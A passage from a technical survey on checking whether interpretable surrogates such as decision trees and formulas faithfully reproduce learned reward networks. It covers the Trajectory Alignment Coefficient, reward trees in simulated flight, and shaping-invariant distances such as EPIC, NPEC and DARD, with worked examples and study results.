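A finite set of comparisons never singles out one reward function. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for Soft-TAC, a training loss derived from the coefficient. Soft-TAC replaces each count of agreement or disagreement with tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)), where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories. This function is smooth, so the loss can be minimised by gradient descent. As α grows, the tanh term approaches 1 if trajectory 1 has the higher return and −1 if trajectory 2 does. In that limit, with noise-free labels and a model able to fit them, a reward function minimises the loss if and only if it orders every labelled pair correctly. Reward functions that do so can still differ in other ways.

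Ranking agreement is most misleading when two features always occur together in the trajectories. In the Atari game Breakout, a player scores by hitting bricks with a ball, and each hit removes a brick. Kalra and Brown trained a tree on ranked games and found that it rewarded frames with many bricks missing. They saw no sign that it recognised the ball hitting a brick. Better games leave fewer bricks, so rewarding missing bricks or rewarding hits would rank the training games in much the same way. They call such cases silent misalignment, because an agent can play well without any sign that its reward is wrong. Similarly, if a network rewards missing bricks and its surrogate formula rewards hits, the two could agree closely on ordinary games, and an auditor who read the formula would be wrong about what the network rewards.

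In Beam Rider, a game about shooting enemy ships, the tree had a fault that did affect behaviour. It gave a reward of 1 to frames in which a shot was about to hit, but 0 to frames with the yellow flash of a destroyed ship. A similar flash appears when the player loses a life, and the tree apparently did not distinguish the two. Agents trained on the trees, and on a network from the earlier T-REX method, moved to one side of the screen and never fired. The researchers could find the fault in the tree before training an agent, but not in the network.

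A surrogate can also rank single trajectories as the network does but rank policies with uncertain results differently. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a car's return is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which beats staying parked. Suppose a network instead assigns the crash a return of −200. It ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but the risky policy's expected return falls to −11. A surrogate with the original returns would have a perfect τ on the three trajectories, yet it would rank the risky policy above staying parked, while the network would rank it below.

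Comparing averages over many runs of each policy would reveal the difference. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient allows this because it can rank probability distributions over trajectories. In the original example, the person would rather stay parked than take the gamble. The reward function ranks that pair incorrectly and the other five correctly, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

### How many trajectories to compare

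Muslimani and colleagues tested how the number of trajectories affects the coefficient in Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world with food and water in its corners, where an agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Instead of an expert's judgments, they used a known measure, the number of steps without hunger. They computed the coefficient for 54 reward functions on 1,200 trajectories and on smaller subsets, then compared how the full set and each subset ranked the reward functions. Over 50 repeats, the average rank correlation was 0.83 with 12 trajectories, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100.

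Twelve trajectories give 66 pairs, so a small test can be informative if the trajectories differ enough. The researchers recommend mixing clearly different behaviours, because trajectories from one region can't reveal errors in another. For their user study, they chose four low-return, four medium-return and four high-return trajectories from partly trained agents. All twelve started in the same state so that shaping would not affect the result.

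In that study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions. They picked the one that led to better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% with an added plot of the rankings. The study took the expert's ranking from the same measure it later used to judge the policies, which gave the coefficient an advantage it might not have with a real expert's judgement.

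*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) uses 400 preferences about a racing game to check how well the coefficient predicts which trained agents the judge will prefer. The coefficient became reliable only above a certain number of preferences. The design runs had collected 10 preferences per round for at most four rounds, probably too few for the coefficient to help much. Distillation doesn't have this shortage of preferences, because the network can order any number of pairs with very little compute. It is still hard to find trajectories varied enough to reveal a disagreement between the surrogate and the network.

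The 2026 study by Muslimani, Du and colleagues used a person's preferences instead of an oracle's. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips from LunarLander, and 11 practitioners then set the eight weights of its reward function by hand. Five saw only the returns for each pair, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 20% of test landings for the group that saw only returns and 63% for the group that also saw the coefficient. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the standard errors were about 20 percentage points.

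Muslimani, Du and colleagues also trained reward models with Soft-TAC and with the usual log-likelihood loss. In LunarLander, agents landed on the pad in 70% of tests with Soft-TAC and 50% with log-likelihood, a difference that could be due to chance. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, agents trained on the learned reward networks had returns of 1,011 with Soft-TAC and 991 with log-likelihood, compared with 2,540 for agents trained on the true reward. The difference was clearest in Gran Turismo 7, where the model had to learn a single weight, the reward for progress along the track. Soft-TAC gave a weight of 7.0 and an average lap time of 270.7 seconds, and log-likelihood gave 0.5 and 277.7 seconds.

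The lower weight resulted from pairs that the model could not order correctly. Under log-likelihood, these pairs pulled the weight down until they balanced the pairs that pulled it up. Soft-TAC nearly ignores a pair once the model misorders it by a large enough margin. Someone could use Soft-TAC to fit a small tree or formula to a network's rankings, but the pairs it nearly ignores might be the ones an auditor needs to know about.

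### Reward trees in simulated flight

Bewley and colleagues (2022) compared trees with networks on several of these scores. They scored both against the oracle reward, so their results don't directly measure fidelity to a network.

The agent flew a simulated jet in three tasks. In Follow, it had to turn and fly in formation with another jet. In Chase, it had to keep a randomly turning jet close and in view without dropping below an altitude of 50. In Land, it had to approach a runway. Each run produced 200 trajectories of at most 25 steps. After each trajectory, the oracle compared it with randomly chosen earlier ones, giving up to 1,000 preferences in all, and the method updated the reward model before the next trajectory. The researchers ran every combination of task and model ten times.

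The method built each tree in four stages. It first used the preferences to estimate a return for each whole trajectory. It then divided that return equally among the trajectory's steps and gave each leaf the average return of the steps inside it. Third, it grew the tree with splits that reduced either the variance or the 0-1 loss, and finally it pruned the tree. The networks had three layers of 256 units and trained on log-likelihood.

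The table adds the networks' results to the tree medians given earlier. The values are regret ratios, where 0 corresponds to an agent trained on the oracle and 1 to a random policy. Figures in brackets are for the best of the ten runs.

| Task | Network | Tree, 0-1 splits | Tree, variance splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
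| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

Negative regret means that the agent did better than one trained directly on the oracle reward, perhaps because the learned reward was easier to optimise. The networks had the lowest median regret in every task, even though the trees with 0-1 splits predicted the oracle's preferences more accurately in Follow and Land. Bewley and colleagues conclude that reproducing a set of preferences and learning a good policy are different problems.

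These trees' lead may also be partly due to overfitting. Their splits were chosen to reduce this loss, and the loss was measured on the same preferences that the models had learned from. Ranking agreement, like error on single transitions, therefore needs to be measured on held-out data.

They also compared the models on 200 separate trajectories for each task. They generated these with a planning algorithm that used the oracle reward, randomly varying the number of planning rounds from 1 to 50 and the number of candidate action sequences from 4 to 50. Some flights were nearly optimal and others barely better than random. They then calculated the correlation between learned and oracle rewards on single transitions, and Kendall's τ between the two rewards' rankings of whole trajectories. Trees with 0-1 splits generally scored higher on both measures than trees with variance splits, and the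 networks scored about the same as the 0-1 trees or slightly higher. The two measures mostly rose and fell together, but models that ranked trajectories similarly could differ in how well they matched the individual rewards.

Ranking agreement was also an imperfect predictor of regret. For each task, Bewley and colleagues drew a map of all 30 learned reward functions and the oracle, placing functions with similar rankings close together. Functions further from the oracle tended to produce worse policies, but there were exceptions.

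The gap between trees and networks was widest in Follow, where the oracle reward is a weighted sum of three features. It was narrower in the other tasks, where the reward has more terms and sudden jumps. This pattern is plausible because a tree has to approximate a smooth slope with steps, though the researchers say it needs further tests. If it holds, the smoothness of a reward network may matter more to a distilled tree than the network's size.

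The scores can miss rules that apply to few steps, such as the altitude limit of 50 that the best Chase tree learned. This tree has 17 leaves, and its rewards have a correlation of 0.903 with the oracle's over all the steps flown during training. An agent trained on it slightly outperformed one trained on the oracle. The tree learned the altitude limit even though only 30 steps, from four trajectories, fell into the low-altitude leaf that the researchers examined. In all 49 comparisons between a trajectory that visited this leaf and one that visited its neighbour, the oracle had preferred the one that visited the neighbour.

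The tree does not capture the ideal distance of 20 between the jets, because its lowest distance threshold is 43.3. One leaf contains a single step, taken when the other jet was more than 73 units away. That step came from the eighth-best trajectory in the set, and the method seems to have given it an undeserved share of the credit. Such an error hardly affects the ranking of whole trajectories, but anyone reading the leaf would conclude that a large distance can be good.

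Cutting the number of preferences or trajectories to a quarter caused no major drop in performance, and the oracle could get about 20% of its comparisons wrong before performance fell significantly. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023), a follow-up, again reports that trees with around 20 leaves come close to networks. It too relies on oracle preferences and leaves tests with human experts to future work.

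### Differentiable trees and the choice of leaf

Kalra and Brown also tested how the form of a tree affects behaviour, using soft trees and again taking an oracle as the standard. They built grid worlds in which each square shows a handwritten digit whose value is the reward. The learner sees only the images and preferences between paths. They tried two kinds of leaf. One chooses among a fixed list of rewards, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the other can output any value between a minimum and a maximum.

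They then found the best policy under each learned reward and measured its true return as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over 100 worlds.

| Reward model | Digits 0–3, 5×5 grid | Digits 0–9, 10×10 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, fixed list, single leaf | 71.7% | 79.6% |
| Tree, any value, single leaf | 95.3% | 92.9% |
| Tree, any value, average over leaves | 98.1% | 97.3% |
| Neural network | 99.5% | 97.7% |
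| Random policy | 7.6% | 7.9% |

In the smaller world, the leaves with a fixed list output only 0 or 3, not the values in between, much as the four-leaf tree merges the rewards for arriving at A and C. Leaves that can take any value avoided most of the loss. With four leaves for four digits, the tree was also easy to read, and heat maps showed which strokes it used to tell the digits apart. The deeper tree for ten digits performed nearly as well as the network, but Kalra and Brown found it hard to work out how the tree sorted the images.

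On Atari games the trees fell further behind. The researchers trained agents with ten random seeds for each reward and compared interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results to limit the influence of a few lucky runs. The best tree scored 29.3 in Breakout, against 48.9 for the T-REX network, and 94.9 in Beam Rider, against 254.9. In Breakout, the same tree had a higher plain average than the network, 83.5 against 58.3, because its results varied greatly from seed to seed.

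## How can a distance ignore differences that change no policy?

Ranking scores account for shaping by controlling where trajectories start and end. Another approach removes the shaping from both reward functions and then compares them one transition at a time. This requires knowing exactly which changes to a reward don't affect the policy.

### Why shaping leaves the best policies unchanged

If the only reward is for reaching a distant goal, an agent that acts at random may take a long time to find it. Shaping is meant to speed up training by adding smaller rewards for progress, but these can backfire. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), quotes a 1998 account by Randløv and Alstrøm of an agent learning to ride a bicycle. The agent earned a reward for getting closer to the goal and lost nothing for getting further from it, so it rode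 in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that potential-based shaping terms, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), are the additions to a reward that are guaranteed not to change the optimal policy. If the potential Φ rises towards the goal, the bicycle gains reward when it approaches and loses it when it turns back, so without discounting a full circle adds no net reward.

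With discounting, the potentials along a trajectory still cancel except at its ends, as they did for the two-step paths. After T steps they leave γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and for an endless trajectory the first term shrinks to zero. Every policy's expected return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot influence. This preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best.

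In the three-state example, the network's potential is 6 at B and 0 elsewhere. An agent that starts at B, moves to C and stays there gets a return of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 under the goal formula and −5 + ½ × 2 = −4 under the network. An agent that stays at B for ever gets 0 under the goal formula and −6 under the network, so both returns are 6 lower under the network than under the goal formula.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any addition without this form can make a worse policy look optimal unless one assumes more about the environment. When the environment is known, more changes are harmless, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the full set that preserves the optimal policies of a given task. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability,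 raising the reward for one outcome by 1 and lowering it for the other by 1 leaves the expected reward unchanged. This change is called S′-redistribution, and it stops being harmless when the probabilities change.

### When two rewards are equivalent

Gleave and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if one positive number λ and one bounded potential Φ satisfy

R₂(s, a, s′) = λ·R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

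for every transition. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, wherever the agent starts and whatever its actions lead to.

The definition also covers a constant offset, because adding c to every reward is the same as shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. With γ = 0.5, a constant potential of −2 adds 1 to each reward.

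All this assumes that trajectories never end. If episodes have a finite length, the potential must be zero at every terminal state, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. A constant offset breaks this rule, which is why adding 10 to each reward can change the behaviour of an agent that can end an episode early. A surrogate can be equivalent to the network by the definition above and still lead to different behaviour in a task whose episodes end. Using a shaping-invariant distance for such a task therefore requires a separate check that the potential separating the two rewards is zero wherever an episode can stop.

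### Removing the shaping

Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, has two stages. The first is canonicalisation, which maps all rewards that differ only by shaping to a single representative:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently from one distribution, A is an action drawn from another, and E is the average over these draws. The lower-case s, a and s′ make up the transition whose reward is being canonicalised.

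Each term in the average cancels one effect of the potential. Raising Φ(s) by 1 lowers both the reward for the transition and the average reward for leaving s by 1, so subtracting that average, E[R(s, A, S′)], cancels the change. Raising Φ(s′) by 1 raises the reward for the transition by γ and lowers the average reward for leaving s′ by 1, so adding γ times that average cancels the change. Both averages also include the potentials of the random next states S′. The last term removes these potentials, which is possible only because S and S′ have the same distribution, and it also removes any constant offset.

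The formula in effect shapes the reward again, using the average reward for leaving each state as the new potential. The result is always equivalent to the original reward.

Canonicalisation also spreads an error on one transition to others, because the error enters the averages. Gleave and colleagues calculated a limit on this effect. If the reward for taking action u in state x and arriving at x′ changes by λ, the shaping that the formula applies changes by at most λ(1 + γp(x))·p(u)·p(x′), where p is the probability of drawing each state or action. With three equally likely states, γ = 0.5 and rewards that ignore the action, an error of 1 can shift other canonical rewards by up to 0.39. With a thousand equally likely states, the limit is about 0.001. Spreading the draws over many states and actions therefore keeps one odd network output from distorting the whole comparison.

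### Comparing what is left

The second stage computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonicalised rewards over a coverage distribution of transitions. The EPIC distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2)

Canonicalisation removes the shaping, and a positive scale factor does not change the correlation, so equivalent rewards are at distance 0. The maximum distance is 1, for canonical rewards with a correlation of −1. Distance does not vary linearly with correlation. Uncorrelated canonical rewards are at a distance of 0.71, and even a correlation of 0.99 gives a distance of 0.07.

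EPIC is a pseudometric. The distance from a reward to itself is zero, the distance is the same in both directions, and going from one reward to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Unlike a metric, a pseudometric can assign distance zero to two different functions. EPIC needs this property because equivalent rewards can look entirely different.

The two stages can draw their transitions differently. Wulfe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that the first stage draws S, A and S′ independently, even if no action leads from S to S′, while the second draws them jointly from the coverage distribution. Skalse and colleagues note that some of EPIC's theoretical results fail when the two stages use different distributions.

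In a large environment, both stages need sampling. Gleave and colleagues draw one batch of transitions from the coverage distribution and another of state-action pairs. For each transition in the first batch, they replace the averages for leaving s and s′ with means over the second batch. They omit the formula's last term because it is the same for every transition and so cannot affect a correlation. The number of reward evaluations grows with the product of the two batch sizes. Batches of 32,768 each require about a billion, and batches of 4,096 about 17 million. For a distilled surrogate, evaluating the network will probably take most of the computing time, because a small tree or formula runs quickly.

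### Solving the three-state example

Giving all states and transitions equal weight, the calculation fits on a page. The network's average reward is 4/3 for leaving A, −14/3 for leaving B and 4/3 for leaving C, and −2/3 overall. The average for B is 6 lower than the others, exactly its potential. For the move from B to A, the canonical reward is

−6 + ½ × 4/3 + 14/3 + ½ × 2/3 = −1/3

The table gives the canonical rewards for all nine moves.

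| Move | Network | Goal formula | Four-leaf tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | −1/3 | −1/3 | 1/6 |
| A to B | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| A to C | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| B to A | −1/3 | −1/3 | 1/6 |
| B to B | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| B to C | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| C to A | −1/3 | −1/3 | 1/6 |
| C to B | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| C to C | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The goal formula and the network now agree on every move, so the distance between them is 0. The tree's canonical rewards have a correlation of 0.5 with the network's, which gives a distance of √((1 − 0.5)/2) = 0.5.

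Subtracting the network's shaping from the tree leaves a reward of 0.5 for arriving at A or C and 0 for arriving at B, which shows that the tree reproduced the shaping but lost the goal. The raw rewards of the network and the tree had a correlation of 0.99 because both contained the same shaping term, which was large enough to outweigh everything else. Canonicalisation therefore removes both a false disagreement between the network and the goal formula and a false agreement between the network and the tree.

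The two scores also disagree about how the tree improves as it grows.

| Leaves | R² | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | undefined |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 |

With one leaf, every canonical reward is zero, so the correlation is undefined. The third and fourth leaves raise R² without reducing the tree's EPIC distance from the network. The third leaf increases that distance because the tree then distinguishes arrivals at B for only some starting states. Nearly all the reduction in EPIC distance comes from the last two leaves, which a penalty on size would remove first.

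### Searching for the nearest equivalent reward

A more obvious way to ignore shaping is to search over equivalent rewards. Gleave and colleagues define such a distance as a baseline, called Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC). It finds the reward closest to the second reward among all those equivalent to the first, and measures the remaining gap as an average error, such as the mean absolute or squared error. This gap depends on the scale of the second reward, so NPEC divides it by the gap that the same search leaves when the first reward is zero everywhere. Searching over the equivalents of both rewards would not work, because scaling both down can bring any two rewards arbitrarily close.

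NPEC is not always symmetric. Gleave and colleagues' counterexample has two states and a single action that leaves the agent where it is. Without discounting, shaping adds nothing when the agent stays in place, so only the scale can change. The first reward is 0 in one state and 2 in the other, and the second is 1 in both. The best scaling of the first reward halves it to 0 and 1, which leaves an average absolute error of 1/2 against the second. No scaling of the second reward brings its average absolute error against the first below 1. NPEC divides each of these errors by the error of a zero reward, which is 1 in both cases, so it is 1/2 in one direction and 1 in the other.

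The asymmetry comes from the absolute error. With squared error, the same pair has a distance of 0.71 in both directions. In the three-state example, also with squared error, the NPEC distance from the network is 0 for the goal formula and 0.87 for the tree. The 0.87 is not comparable with EPIC's 0.5, because the two distances turn the same mismatch into different numbers.

In a small environment, the best potential can be computed exactly. For larger environments, Gleave and colleagues represented the potential with a neural network and trained it by gradient descent, which converged reliably only if the scale and offset started near their best values. An imperfect search leaves too large a gap, and NPEC divides one such gap by another, so its estimate may be too high or too low. In two simulated walking tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the estimates often exceeded 1, although the true value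 cannot.

### Tests on handwritten rewards

Gleave and colleagues compared the distances on rewards they wrote by hand, so that they knew which pairs were equivalent. They did not use a reward network or surrogate.

The smallest test uses a three-by-three grid. Two of its rewards, Sparse and Dense, look different but are equivalent, and EPIC gives a distance of 0 between them. Two others, Path and Cliff, are 0.27 apart, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. If every move succeeds, Path and Cliff have the same optimal policy, so watching trained agents would not be enough to tell them apart. If the agent may slip, the best policy for Cliff is to move to the top row, taking a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling into a square with a penalty of 4.

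Whether 0.27 overstates the difference depends on the purpose. Someone auditing a network for use in other environments would want to know about this difference between the network and a surrogate. In a single environment without slipping, the difference changes no optimal policy.

In the second test, PointMass, an agent accelerates left or right along a line and tries to reach the origin. The sparse reward is 1 within 0.05 of the origin, and the dense reward adds shaping based on distance. Each has a version with a penalty for acceleration and one without, so there are two equivalent sparse-dense pairs. The EPIC distance was less than 0.001 for both pairs. The NPEC distance was 0.58 for one of them, close to the 0.56 that episode return correlation gives because of the random starts.

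The appendix also reports how long each method took to make 25 comparisons in PointMass and how precise the results were.

| Method | Time | Widest 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, batches of 4,096 | 17 seconds | 0.023 |
| EPIC, batches of 32,768 | 1.9 hours | 0.006 |
| Episode return correlation | 0.4 hours | 0.016 |
| NPEC | 8.3 hours | 0.316 |

NPEC took 31 hours according to the main text, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. It was the slowest method by either figure, and also the least precise. Training policies on the five rewards took about four hours with only three random seeds.

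In Hopper, EPIC missed a similarity that episode return correlation captured. EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71, the value for no correlation, between any reward for running and any reward for backflips. Episode return correlation gave smaller distances when both rewards favoured the same direction, forwards or backwards. Gleave and colleagues consider episode return correlation useful for such cases but warn against relying on it alone.

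A distilled surrogate poses a harder problem than these equivalent pairs because its approximation errors are not shaping. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) added increasingly severe random noise to shaped rewards, so that the differences were only partly shaping. EPIC and two related distances clearly outperformed direct comparison, which skips canonicalisation, when there was no noise, but did no better than it under the most severe noise. A surrogate that fits badly everywhere will therefore score badly with or without canonicalisation. The choice of distance matters most for a surrogate that fits well on average, like the four-leaf tree.

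### From the surrogate to the true reward

A small distance between surrogate and network says nothing by itself about what people want. Because EPIC is a pseudometric, however, the distances combine:

D(surrogate, truth) ≤ D(surrogate, network) + D(network, truth)

If the surrogate is 0.1 from the network and the network is 0.2 from the true reward, then by the triangle inequality the surrogate is between 0.1 and 0.3 from the true reward, provided all three distances use the same distributions. Gleave and colleagues proposed using the inequality for benchmarks in which the true reward takes a lot of resources to evaluate. A researcher fits to the true reward, once, a stand-in that takes fewer resources, then compares every learned reward with the stand-in.

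Outside such benchmarks, nobody can measure the distance from the network to the truth, because the truth is in people's heads. An auditor can still use the inequality in the other direction:

D(network, truth) ≥ D(surrogate, truth) − D(surrogate, network)

Suppose the auditor reads a surrogate that is 0.05 from the network and finds that it rewards something badly wrong. If the surrogate is at least 0.4 from every reward the auditor would accept, then by the triangle inequality the network is at least 0.35 from every such reward, so the fault is in the network and not just in the approximation. The four-leaf tree is 0.5 from the network, so it would have to be more than 0.5 from every acceptable reward to show that the network is at fault.

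Similarly, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping learned rewards by distance, interpreting one member of a group and extending the findings to the others. They justify this with a proof that a small EPIC distance limits regret, which is the return an agent loses under one reward by following the best policy for the other.

The bounds loosen quickly, though. If two steps each have a correlation of 0.99, their distances add up to 0.14, which guarantees only that the correlation between the first reward and the last is at least 0.96. The bounds also apply to the coverage distribution as a whole, so they cannot show that a particular rule in the surrogate is present in the network.

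### Simplifying the network before fitting

If shaping changes no optimal policy, a surrogate tree does not need leaves to reproduce it. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search for the potential that makes a given reward easiest to read. They define an objective that is low for readable rewards and minimise it by gradient descent on the potential. Their method needs only the reward function's outputs, so it works with any network.

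Jenner and Gleave tried two kinds of penalty. The sparsity penalty is the average absolute reward, or the average of log(1 + |r|), and favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. The smoothness penalty applies the same functions to the difference between successive rewards, and favours rewards that change slowly over time. Neither fully captures readability, so they suggest computing several versions and letting the reader choose.

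In the three-state example, minimizing the sparsity cost recovers the goal formula. The average absolute reward falls from 22/9 (about 2.4) for the network to 1/3 for the goal formula, the lowest value any potential can give. A tree grown on this simplified reward splits only once, on whether the move ends at C. Its two leaves are enough for an EPIC distance of 0 from the network, while a tree grown on the network's raw output needs six leaves to reach 0. The two-leaf tree has an R² of −0.15 against the raw output, so anyone who simplifies the reward first has to score the tree with a measure that ignores shaping.

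EPIC's canonical form is a poor substitute for this search because it is designed for comparing rewards rather than reading them. For example, a reward of 1 for moving from A to C and 0 for every other move is about as simple as possible, but its canonical form takes five different values, so a tree would need five leaves to reproduce it.

Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on a ten-by-ten grid, with a reward of 1 at a goal in one corner. In one version they added shaping based on the distance to the goal, and in another they added random shaping, which made the reward very hard to read. Preprocessing recovered a reward close to the original both times. It also worked on a reward for following a diagonal path, even though that reward is not sparse.

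Preprocessing worked less well on rewards learned from data. On the same grid, a reward table learned from an oracle's preferences still looked very noisy after preprocessing, although the goal tended to stand out a little more. A table learned from expert demonstrations was even further from the oracle reward. In the mountain car task, small reward networks trained on an oracle's preferences became considerably simpler, especially when the oracle had used a shaped reward, but some noise remained. Because preprocessing had removed nearly all the complexity from shaped versions of the true reward, the researchers concluded that the remaining noise was probably a real error in the networks.

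Such noise is part of the network's reward function, and no choice of potential removes it, so a surrogate that omits it is less faithful to the network. Jenner and Gleave contrast their method with earlier work by Russell and Santos, who fitted a simpler model that is usually not equivalent to the original reward function. The two methods can be combined by first preprocessing the reward to remove differences that change no policy, then approximating the rest with a tree or formula. Jenner and Gleave did only the first step and showed the simplified rewards as heat maps and graphs.

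### When the shaping is worth reproducing

Equivalent rewards have the same best policies, but an agent may find those policies much faster with one than with another. Muslimani and colleagues write that the common reason for shaping a reward is to speed up training. The ideal potential for a state is the best return the agent can achieve from it. According to Klassen's slides, this potential makes the best achievable return under the shaped reward zero from every state, so an agent can choose well by looking only one step ahead. A badly chosen potential can draw exploration to the wrong states and slow learning, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), though the optimal policy remains the same.

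The network in the three-state example has a potential of this bad kind. It gives a reward of 3 for moving from A to B and 1 for moving from A to C, so an agent that has not yet learned what follows will prefer B. The agent finds out only afterwards that leaving B brings a penalty of 5 or 6. Under the goal formula, the immediate reward already favours C. An agent would therefore probably learn faster with the formula than with the network, but using the formula to predict what an agent trained on the network would do early in training would give the wrong answer.

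Jenner and Gleave acknowledge that where optimisation is difficult, an agent trained on the original reward may end up with a different policy from one trained on the simplified version, even though the two rewards are equivalent in theory. EPIC cannot detect this because the EPIC distance between the two rewards is zero.

A surrogate can keep both kinds of information in separate lines. For the three-state network, one line would give a reward of 1 for arriving at C, and a second would add shaping with a potential of 6 at B. Together they reproduce all nine rewards exactly. EPIC can score the first line alone, and mean squared error can score the two combined.

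## What if the comparison uses transitions that cannot happen?

EPIC's canonicalisation averages rewards over states drawn independently of each other, so it may rely mostly on transitions that the environment never produces. In a ten-by-ten grid where an agent can move one square in any of four directions, there are 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 combinations of start, action and finish, but the agent can make fewer than 400 of them, according to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. If EPIC draws states and actions uniformly, about 99% of the transitions it averages over are impossible.

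Including impossible transitions is harmless for a handwritten reward that has sensible values everywhere. But a reward network learns only from transitions that happened. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A network will output a reward for this, but its training didn't make that reward meaningful. A surrogate fitted to real transitions also outputs arbitrary values there, which need not match the network's. The EPIC distance can then be large even if the two functions agree on every transition that can happen.

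EPIC includes such transitions because they may be possible in another environment. This reason is stronger when measuring fidelity than when measuring accuracy. The network's reward for teleporting is noise as an estimate of what people want. But if someone moves the network to an environment where teleporting is possible, that reward will affect the agent's behaviour, so a faithful surrogate should reproduce it. If the environment will stay the same, including these transitions only distorts the comparison.

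### Averaging over reachable states

For environments that will stay the same, Wulfe and colleagues propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). It needs a transition model T, which gives the probability of each next state after an action. The canonical reward is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

This looks almost the same as EPIC's formula, but S′ is a state the agent can reach from s in one step, and S″ is one it can reach from s′ in one step. The actions come from a grid that covers the whole action range, because an agent in training may try any action. DARD then turns the canonical rewards into a distance the same way EPIC does.

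Shaping cancels one potential at a time, as in EPIC. The average reward for leaving s′ removes γΦ(s′) but introduces γ²Φ(S″), and the average reward for leaving s removes −Φ(s) but introduces −γΦ(S′). The term −γR(S′, A, S″) removes both of the new potentials. This works even if the transition model T is wrong, so equivalent rewards are still at distance 0.

If a reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in, two of the averages cancel, leaving the reward for arriving at s′ minus the average reward for arriving at the states reachable from s. In that case, DARD compares each move with the alternatives the agent had at the time.

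The term R(S′, A, S″) can still involve impossible transitions, because S″ follows s′, not S′. Suppose an agent on a line moves one unit left or right at each step, and the transition is from s = 5 to s′ = 6. S′ follows s, so it is 4 or 6, and S″ follows s′, so it is 5 or 7. Wulfe and colleagues average over every pairing of S′ and S″, including the impossible jump from 4 to 7. EPIC would include jumps across the whole line.

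This term also differs from one transition to the next, so DARD cannot leave it out as EPIC's sampling method does. With 64 actions and one next state for each, computing the term takes 64² = 4,096 rewards per transition, or about 410 million for a batch of 100,000.

### Tests on learned rewards

Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in two simulated environments: Bouncing Balls, where an agent travels to a goal while avoiding moving balls, and Reacher, where a robot arm reaches for a target. They compared each reward with the known true reward, so the results concern accuracy rather than how faithfully a surrogate reproduces a network. They also trained agents on each reward and measured the agents' return under the true reward.

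Three of the rewards were networks. One learned from preferences generated from the true returns. The other two learned to predict a shaped version of the true reward, one on real transitions and the other on shuffled transitions, which pair states at random as EPIC does. The researchers also wrote a reward by hand that matches the shaped reward on possible transitions and returns random noise on impossible ones.

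The table gives averages over five runs, with transitions collected by taking random actions.

| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped true reward | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Same, with noise on impossible moves | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Network, shuffled transitions | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
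| Network, real transitions | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Network, preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, the network trained on real transitions had an EPIC distance of 0.690, close to the 0.71 that indicates no correlation. Yet agents trained on that network did as well as agents trained on the shaped reward. Training the network on shuffled transitions cut the distance to 0.014, so the original distance was high because the network had not been trained on impossible transitions.

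The effect in Bouncing Balls is large partly because Wulfe and colleagues deliberately gave the networks features that go wrong on impossible transitions, such as the squared distance between the balls' old and new positions. In Reacher, where the networks received the plain states and action, the EPIC distance was only 0.182. It was still misleading, because the preference network was slightly closer to the true reward, at 0.165, even though its agents earned less than half as much.

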